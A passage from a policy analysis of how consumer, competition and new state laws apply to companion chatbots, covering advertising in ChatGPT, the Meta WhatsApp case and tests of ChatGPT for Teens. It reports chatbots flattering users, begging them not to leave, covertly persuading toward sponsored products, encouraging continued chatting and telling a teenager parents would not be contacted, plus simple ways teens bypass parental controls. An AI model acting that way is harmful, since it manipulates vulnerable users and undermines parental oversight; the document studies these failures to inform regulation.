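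Another argument is that authorities should enforce the laws they have. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* briefing describes a 2024 review that found the EU's main consumer laws still relevant but only partly effective. The Commission blames weak enforcement and legal uncertainty, among other things. TikTok and other platforms see very little need for new rules. Even Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often forbids deceptive design. She argues that the law has failed in practice because regulators must make a complex legal assessment in each case, which a blacklist would avoid.

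The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year. That figure includes the value of people's lost time and covers far more than chatbots, so it is little help in judging whether the AI provisions are worth their cost. The strongest case for new rules on companion chatbots is for banning a short list of specific tactics, such as refusing to accept a goodbye. Such a ban would cost companies little to follow and be easy to test, while a general duty to avoid "excessive" use would be much harder for them to apply.

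### The United Kingdom

The UK has left the EU, and its consumer law may now fit Martin's case better. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans misleading and aggressive practices, but its list of things that can make consumers vulnerable includes "the circumstances they are in", and these don't have to be especially grave. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

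Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a larger gap. It mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other, so a private conversation with a companion chatbot can fall outside it. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* reports that the government plans to set an age limit for chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships and to restrict similar features for under-18s in other chatbots. Those restrictions could apply to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but adults would still have to rely mainly on consumer law.

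## What can competition law do about exploitation?

Competition law can stop a powerful firm from shutting out rivals. This would help Martin, the electrician whose wife had left him, if one of those rivals treated him better. How likely a rival is to do so depends partly on how chatbot companies make money.

### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose each message costs a company half a cent in computing power. A light user sends 1,000 messages a month and a heavy user sends 3,000.

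| How the company earns money | Monthly profit from the light user | Monthly profit from the heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| A flat subscription of $10 | $5 | −$5 |
| Paid extras: 1,000 free messages, then $1 per 100 | −$5 | $5 |
| Advertising worth one cent per message | $5 | $15 |

A company that charges a flat subscription loses money on heavy users, so it has a reason to answer quickly and let people go. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, that subscriptions therefore broadly align a company's interests with its users'. A company funded by advertising instead earns more when users stay longer, share intimate data and are open to influence.

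That contrast is too simple, because subscribers can cancel. If the cost of a message fell to a tenth of a cent, the company would earn $9 a month from the light user and $7 from the heavy user. But if the light user left after three months while the heavy user grew attached and stayed for a year, the company would earn $27 from the light user and $84 from the heavy one. Companion apps that sell subscriptions and virtual money already send users messages pleading with them not to leave. OpenAI also released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering almost nine months before the company announced any advertising. Companies can therefore exploit users without advertising, though advertising may give them another reason to do so.

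### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The test began on 9 February. By 11 August, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that within six weeks the ads were earning about $100 million a year.

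OpenAI set out its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads must not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a label. Advertisers can't see conversations. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also promised that, during the ad test, it would not show ads to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

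Advertisers can't see the chats, but OpenAI uses the topic of a conversation, and sometimes earlier chats, to choose an ad. The rule about sensitive topics therefore matters, but it may be hard to apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can recognise such topics among billions of personal questions. Martin didn't mention an illness when he wrote that his friends were tired of hearing about his wife, so a system could file that message under relationships and show him an ad for a dating app.

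In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It published no figures, and few dismissals could also mean that people hadn't noticed the ads.

### Do people notice paid influence in an answer?

The risk is greater if the chatbot itself promotes a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models. They had secretly selected a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

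| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
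| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the last column, people who noticed nothing are counted as zero. Labels and a warning helped more people spot the promotion but did not significantly reduce its effect. Neutral placement in the chat was about as ineffective as placement in search. OpenAI's announced format is closer to neutral placement than to active persuasion, so the company's promise to keep ads out of the answers probably protects users more than its labels do.

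The persuaded participants may not have lost much, since a book picked at random for sponsorship could suit them as well as any other. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship and offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The same technique could do more harm if it were used to sell a loan or an unproven treatment for depression.

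An earlier experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), inserted brands into the answers of two older OpenAI models. Between 67% and 88% of those who got the ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those whose answers carried a "sponsored" icon said they had missed it. With the stronger model, participants rated the chatbot more credible with ads than without, perhaps because the brand names looked like references.

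*Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a comparison table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. This simple defence mainly helps users who are comparing products and already suspect that someone is selling to them. Someone looking for comfort late at night is unlikely to use it.

### Will advertising repeat what happened to social media?

Goutbeek expects chatbots to follow the path of social media. Investors first fund a good product that loses money. Once enough people depend on it, the company starts to serve advertisers, who want users' attention and precise targeting. Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. Its users put up with a worse product because leaving Facebook meant losing touch with their friends.

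Chatbots lack that tie, because Martin's assistant works just as well if his sister doesn't use it. Goutbeek thinks emotional attachment could take its place, which would give companies a reason to encourage attachment. The history of social media makes this plausible, but the ads in ChatGPT are too recent to show whether OpenAI will change the chatbot to suit advertisers.

OpenAI responds that advertising pays for free access and higher usage limits. This matters to people who can't afford a subscription, some of whom can't afford a therapist either. Free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and, according to an OpenAI help page, lose access to tools such as image generation.

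Goutbeek would ban ads on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Goutbeek argues that if such a product has medical benefits, the health system should test and provide it, and if it has none, people lose little when free access ends. This argument overlooks people who use one free assistant for homework, job applications and occasional emotional support. A company could also keep its ads by making the assistant refuse to talk to anyone who is upset.

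The paper's narrower proposal would ban only paid influence inside answers. The book experiment supports this ban, and free services could still carry ads separate from the answers. No major provider was selling such influence in April 2026, according to Goutbeek, so a ban would have cost companies little then.

### Does competition make chatbots clingier or safer?

If attachment keeps customers, competition could push companies to create more of it. There is some evidence for this. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of replacing it with a newer model because attached users complained. Replika also reversed its decision to remove erotic role-play after users reacted as if they had lost a partner.

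The opposite view is that people leave products that treat them badly. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, chatbot messages that begged users to stay or described physically restraining them made participants more likely to want to quit the app, and a competitor could win those users. Companies also compete by promising limits on what they will do. After OpenAI announced its ads, Anthropic advertised Claude as free of them, and Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would not put ads into ChatGPT's answers.

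Both views are partly right, because companies compete over what customers notice and care about. Competition may discourage crude begging, but is less likely to remove flattery or the promise of "one more thing", because users mind these less.

Better information could change what companies compete over. European car buyers could hardly compare the safety of different models until 1997, when Euro NCAP, an independent testing programme, began publishing crash ratings. The Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed, and the manufacturer stopped making it. Goutbeek proposes similar ratings for AI companions, covering flattery, emotional manipulation and responses to a crisis. These ratings would probably help a parent choosing an app for a child more than someone who already loves a companion.

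### Why it is hard to leave

A person can download another chatbot in a minute, but the new one won't have their history. Martin's assistant has his customers' details, his usual prices and what he wrote in the spring about feeling overlooked. If he switched, he would have to explain all this again or accept worse answers for a while. Someone who uses a companion chatbot may also feel that deleting the app means abandoning someone.

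Goutbeek recommends requiring companies to let users take their data to a competitor. European data protection law already gives people the right to move some of the data they have provided, but old messages are useful only if the new chatbot can read them. A common format could solve most of Martin's problem with his price quotes.

It would do less for people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot. People who missed GPT-4o still had their OpenAI accounts, but they wanted that model's way of talking back. A rival's chatbot could import every message and still talk differently. Moving the data also gives a second company someone's most private conversations. If Martin moved his history, the new chatbot would have evidence of his loneliness from the first day. His privacy would also be at risk if the second company were less careful or, like Character.AI's developer in October 2026, filed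 for bankruptcy and put users' chats up for sale.

### What competition law can reach

EU law allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse that position. Dominance roughly means having enough market power to ignore competitors and customers. Abuse can include refusing rivals access to something they need, favouring the company's own product, or tying (making customers who want one product take another with it).

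Competition law deals mostly with harm to competition, but EU law also prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair terms on its customers. In 2019 Germany's competition authority used a similar rule in German law to restrict how Facebook combined people's data without their free consent. An authority might try a similar argument against a dominant chatbot company that made users give up intimate data. US law is narrower, because a monopolist generally doesn't break it just by treating customers badly.

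Competition law usually does not cover exploitative design by a company without market power. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, but its users can choose from many other companion apps, so a competition authority would struggle to show dominance. Consumer law, however, applies to companies of any size.

### Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp

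In March 2025, Meta added its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp without users asking for it and displayed it prominently. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation that July. AGCM's *A576* (2025) raises the concern that Meta was using WhatsApp to impose a second service on its customers. The part of the case closest to Martin's problem is the warning that users could become "locked in", partly because the chatbot's answers improve as it learns about them.

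The dispute soon shifted to rival chatbots. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban other general-purpose assistants from the system that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. In December the Italian authority, AGCM, ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, saying the exclusion could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition". The European Commission opened an investigation the same month. The ban took effect in January 2026, and in March Meta let rivals back in for a fee.

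The Commission decided that the fee had much the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order rests on a first assessment that Meta is dominant in messaging and has abused that position. It lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029 (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that without the order the market might have "tipped" before the Commission could reach a decision.

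Meta objected that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid service for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection is reasonable in the case of OpenAI, which has little need for a subsidy. But the order also covers much smaller assistants, such as Luzia and Poke, for which a high fee is a more serious obstacle.

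*Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that Italy closed its case on 8 June because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory. The Commission's order deals with access for rivals, so it is unclear whether anyone is still pursuing Italy's original complaint about adding Meta AI to WhatsApp.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Neither the appeal nor the main investigation appears to have ended by early December 2026.

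The Commission may find its final decision harder to defend. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that abuse is easier to show when a company withdraws access it had already given, as Meta did. However, the law firm expects the final case to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it useful. Meta could cite ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users to argue that rivals don't need WhatsApp, though a new company might have few other ways to reach people.

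The Commission has also acted against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant has, with most of the changes due by August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The Act lets the Commission address favouritism without having to prove an abuse.

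These measures give users more choice, but they don't require any chatbot to flatter less. Opening WhatsApp to competing assistants wouldn't protect Martin from flattery if they all agreed with him that his friends didn't understand him.

### Can rivals agree on safety limits?

Companies that fear losing customers to rivals with more flattering chatbots could all agree to make their chatbots less flattering at the same time, but an agreement between competitors can break competition law.

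US courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices and usually judge other agreements by their effect on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Chatbot companies therefore couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself makes chatbots dangerous, even if that were true. They would have a better chance of defending a narrow agreement, such as a ban on chatbots begging users to stay, if they still competed on price, quality and everything else.

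EU law is somewhat more flexible because it allows an agreement that benefits consumers enough and restricts competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the Commission approved a deal among manufacturers to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. US law also generally protects companies that lobby the government together.

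The suit is about the pace of AI development, not flattery or companionship, but it could make companies more nervous about discussing either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would offer more certainty, but companies might use it as cover for agreeing on prices or release dates. Guidance could give examples of lawful cooperation, such as sharing test results or publishing a safety standard that each company is free to exceed, but it would not stop customers from suing because it doesn't bind the courts. A law banning a specific tactic would avoid most of this difficulty,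 since every company would have to stop using the tactic and none would need an agreement with its rivals to do so.

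## Do the new chatbot laws and company safeguards work?

American states began passing laws specifically about chatbots in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* names Utah, New York, California and Maine among the states active that year, and Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. Companies have also added their own safeguards. Most of these measures are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, but testers have found that several safeguards often fail to switch on when they should.

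California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) is a good example of the first wave of chatbot laws. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it.

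In September 2026 California added a stricter law to protect children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the old duties may lapse six months before most of the new ones start.

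### Telling people that it is a machine

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to users of every age at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement but doesn't make companies repeat the notice.

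Notices that a chatbot is an AI barely inconvenience users, and they could help the few who are confused about what they are talking to. For everyone else, the evidence is discouraging. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people just as much when they knew it came from an AI. Those experiments did not measure attachment, and researchers do not appear to have tested whether repeated notices make people less attached to a companion chatbot over months. Chen and Hiniker's interviews give some reason to doubt that they would, since at least one participant loved his companion while knowing it was virtual. A notice could even hurt someone who is talking to a chatbot because nobody else is awake.

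*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels.

### Break reminders and time limits

SB 243 requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening might never see one. Washington's law sets the interval for minors at one hour. New York's law covers adults, and requires a notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Martin, the electrician who started typing at one in the morning, would have seen his second notice at four, after he had used up his free messages.

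On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that these would include break reminders. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT, about half before the launch and half after, and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

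The testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Each appeared in a single chat of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The feature seems to measure the length of each chat, so the count resets when a teenager opens a new one.

Adam's Law goes beyond reminders. By default, it will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can raise the limits. These limits are harder to ignore than a pop-up, but the two hours cover only one company's chatbots, so a determined 15-year-old can switch to another company's. The clause also makes no exception for a child who reaches the limit while talking about suicide. Ambrose opposes legal time limits and prefers that parents set their own. Nobody has shown that one hour is the right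 limit, and it may be too short for a teenager revising for an exam.

### Crisis protocols

A company can't offer a companion chatbot in California unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. New York requires a protocol too. These duties also protect adults, unlike the break reminders.

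The Institute's test gives some idea of how reliable such referrals are. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The testers then sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched the teen version.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
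| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and may be chance. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied by topic. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings didn't necessarily cause these differences.

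Reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT wrote was clinically sound, but they worried that it asked fewer questions after the launch. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did. OpenAI may have cut follow-up questions to make the chatbot less clingy, which critics of companion apps have asked for. If so, it removed useful questions too. ChatGPT still invited users to keep talking. After one tester described symptoms of psychosis, it closed with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

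SB 243 sets no success rate. The Institute expects a chatbot to respond properly at least 95% of the time to the most severe harms, but a company could fall far short of that and still say it maintains a protocol. Raising the rate can also lead chatbots to offer crisis resources when they aren't needed. ChatGPT already did this in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that didn't call for any, and a teenager who sees a helpline number every day may stop reading it.

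In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. That would be better than a phone number for many people, but more expensive. At ChatGPT's scale it would take thousands of staff, and users would lose the privacy that led some of them to confide in a chatbot.

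### Working out who is a child

Every rule for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. SB 243 applies its extra duties only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

OpenAI tries to infer users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, including the topics they raise and the times they are active. OpenAI said in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it would default to the under-18 version when it was unsure. The Institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. A week of staged chats may not resemble a real child's use, and OpenAI's system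 also considers how old the account is. Even so, it is hard to see why stating an age of 13 didn't trigger the switch.

A more sensitive system would catch more children but inconvenience more adults. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The software would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults into the teen version and miss 10,000 minors. A third of those in the teen version would be adults, who would have to prove their age to get out.

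To prove their age, users usually have to show an identity document or their face to another company. Users of companion chatbots have particular reason to dislike this, because it can link their names to conversations about sex or illness. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to settle disputes about their age.

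Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbot services to check users' ages before letting them see sexually explicit and certain other harmful material. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces the codes, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

California's Adam's Law, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, is milder. A company must either use an age signal sent by the device or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. The signal relies on the age someone enters when setting up the device, so nobody has to upload a passport, but it fails when a child borrows a parent's tablet. Ambrose opposes checking every user's age but proposes a fairly similar "child flag", which parents could switch on once per device. The main difference is that Ambrose's flag would stay off unless parents acted, while California asks for an age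 on every device.

### Parental controls

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Parents can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

The Institute found that changing the device's time zone defeated Quiet Hours. It also found that a teenager could bypass Study Hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it. An earlier test, FOSI's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, used a simulated teen account in November 2025, before the teen version existed. It found problems with age checks, delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases inside the chat.

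Parental controls that a clever 16-year-old can get around may still be useful for a 13-year-old at bedtime. A bigger weakness is that teenagers choose whether to link accounts and can unlink them at any time. Only about half of the parents in Pew's survey knew that their child used chatbots. Parental controls are therefore most useful for children whose parents already pay attention.

Adam's Law partly deals with this by making the strict settings the default. Notifications and most long-term memory will be off, and nobody can switch them on unless a parent has linked an account.

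### Alerts to parents

Alerts are the most ambitious of OpenAI's controls. If its systems detect signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, the company tells the linked parent by email, text message or app notification. Since August 2026, it has also sent alerts for signs of an eating disorder.

The Institute tested the alerts in two ways. First, its testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, gave teenage ages, and linked each account to a parent's before chatting. They played four invented teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts who lived with an abusive father. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

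Second, they counted the alerts that arrived during weeks of ordinary testing on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the teen version | After the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within the hour |

The main result, two alerts for 450 prompts, may make the system look worse than it is. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline, but not necessarily a message to a parent, and a parent wouldn't need a separate email for each prompt. Still, the system didn't send repeat alerts as conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued, and the alerts didn't include the time of the chat that triggered them.

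OpenAI said the findings were inaccurate because "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI needs this time to check the parent's identity, since linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour.

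The Institute replied that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it didn't publish how many. The number matters because, if alerts worked half the time, the chance of seeing no alerts would be under 2% with six such accounts but 25% with two.

There is a similar problem with the Institute's own explanation, that alerts depend on weeks of worrying history and not on how serious a message is. The accounts that received alerts did have a long history, but they had also been linked for longer, and at least some were paid accounts while the silent ones were free. The test can't separate these possibilities. (Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, as ABC News notes, which makes it an unlikely source of unfair criticism but doesn't settle a technical dispute.)

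Even by OpenAI's own description, a parent who links their account to their teenager's after a frightening evening may get no warning that night. In one test on a linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact the teenager's parents. A teenager who believes this may say things they would otherwise keep private, then feel betrayed if their parents are alerted.

Faster alerts are possible. The Institute says that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

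But an alert can also do harm. The invented 14-year-old's father was abusive, and telling him might have put her in danger. Under Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent, provided that this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The child must also know in advance that a parent may be told. This seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves a company to judge from a chat log whether a home is safe.

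### Keeping minors off companions altogether

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day. After the ban, they could still use the app to make stories and videos.

No published study appears to show what happened to those teenagers, who had about four weeks' notice of the change. Some will have been better off. Others may have moved to apps with fewer protections or signed up again as adults, and a few probably grieved for characters they had talked to every day.

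Lawmakers have proposed bans too. California's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it could amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, because a language model that causes such harm once in a million replies is still capable of it, and no company could honestly promise that its model never will. In Congress, the GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors outright and require companies to verify ages. It does not appear to have become law.

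Ambrose objects that bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. Bans would most hurt isolated teenagers, including those who can't talk to their parents because their parents are the problem. That is a stronger argument for letting them use a general-purpose assistant with a good crisis protocol than for letting them have a simulated girlfriend. But a law has to distinguish between the two, and many products are hard to classify.

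### Banning the tactics

Adam's Law leaves children access to companions but tries to change how the chatbots behave. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
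- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive flattery, or encouraging the child to hide their use.

This list addresses the problems that researchers have documented more directly than any notice does. An early version of SB 243 would have done some of the same by banning reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law dropped the ban.

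ChatGPT for Teens shows which of these rules are easy to follow. OpenAI's standard for teenagers already bars romantic language, emotional dependence and claims of feelings. The Institute tested 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, using accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, but it answered as the user's partner when a question assumed they were in a relationship, such as "Are you cheating on me?"

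ChatGPT's friendly talk hardly changed. It still named a favourite colour and still agreed to talk all night, though it added that sleep is important. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Companies can apparently enforce a clear ban on romance quite well but have more trouble limiting a warm tone that runs through thousands of harmless replies.

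Courts may also have trouble applying rules against "excessive" praise, because what counts as excessive is a matter of opinion, and companies could challenge such rules on free-speech grounds. Ambrose warns lawmakers against making sycophancy a scapegoat. But developers can already measure flattery and greatly reduce it, so a requirement to take reasonable measures against it is feasible.

These laws and safeguards do very little for adults. The Chinese draft is an exception because it covered users of all ages. It required companion services to offer an easy way to leave, forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to go, and told them to stop when a user asked. Those rules would prohibit most of the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. But the draft also told companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, which would mean closer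 monitoring of private conversations. The rules on leaving don't require this monitoring, so another country could adopt them alone.

### Software that warns the user

People could also protect themselves with a separate program, such as the prototype AI Watchdog, the cartoon dog that barks at suspicious messages. It runs in the browser and uses its own small language model to check each of the chatbot's messages for five kinds of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept it separate so that a model wouldn't be checking its own output. They chose a model that anyone can download, which could eventually run on the user's own computer and keep the conversation private.

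Their experiment compared four types of warning with no warning. Two taught people about manipulation before the chat, and two alerted them to it during the chat. One of each pair included a prompt that required a response. Only the warning during the chat without a prompt clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. Earlier research had found that lessons similar to those given before the chat help people judge misinformation. Manipulation in a conversation may be harder to judge because it is mixed with real help.

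Each version had only about 30 users (150 people in five groups), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody has shown that a barking dog would affect someone who loves the chatbot.

With longer use, people also learn to ignore repeated warnings, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which varying the warnings' appearance slowed this down. Another study they cite found that a monitor that makes mistakes can steer people away from accurate information. Someone also has to install the monitor. People who trusted AI more were likelier to follow the chatbot's steering, and they may also be the least likely to think they need a monitor.

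### Reports, audits and the right to sue

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. The figure will be hard to interpret. A company might report more referrals because more of its users are in crisis, because it detects them better, because it has grown, or because it sends helpline numbers to people asking about attention deficit disorder. Requiring companies to also report how many users they have would at least make it possible to compare referral rates.

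Outside audits could reveal more. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 243 originally required them, but the final version doesn't. Adam's Law does, with the first due by January 2029 for existing chatbots and another every two years. The auditor must be independent, but the company chooses and pays it. The public will see only a high-level summary. Earlier drafts would have sent every full report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual overview. Under the final law, the attorney general gets a summary and may ask for the full report "for cause".

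The chatbots that companies offered in 2026 will probably be discontinued well before 2029. The Institute published its test of ChatGPT for Teens, including the methods and failures, seven weeks after the launch, and the test led OpenAI to correct a help page. Audits can use internal data that testers like the Institute never see, so both are worth having.

Both California laws also let people sue to enforce them. Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can ask for a court order, lawyers' fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Unlike ordinary product liability law, SB 243 makes small injuries worth suing over by setting a minimum award. If a company's app failed once to remind each of 10,000 users it knew were minors to take a break, the company could owe $10 million. Each minor would still have to show that the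 missing reminder had injured them, and it is unclear whether every missed reminder would count as a separate violation.

Adam's Law gives a similar right to children who suffer actual harm, and to their parents. It covers failures in crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and the bans on harmful replies, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

Neither law would help Martin, because he is an adult who knew he was talking to software and never mentioned suicide. The company broke no rule in either by keeping him up until four, so he would have to rely on general consumer law.

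### A patchwork of state laws

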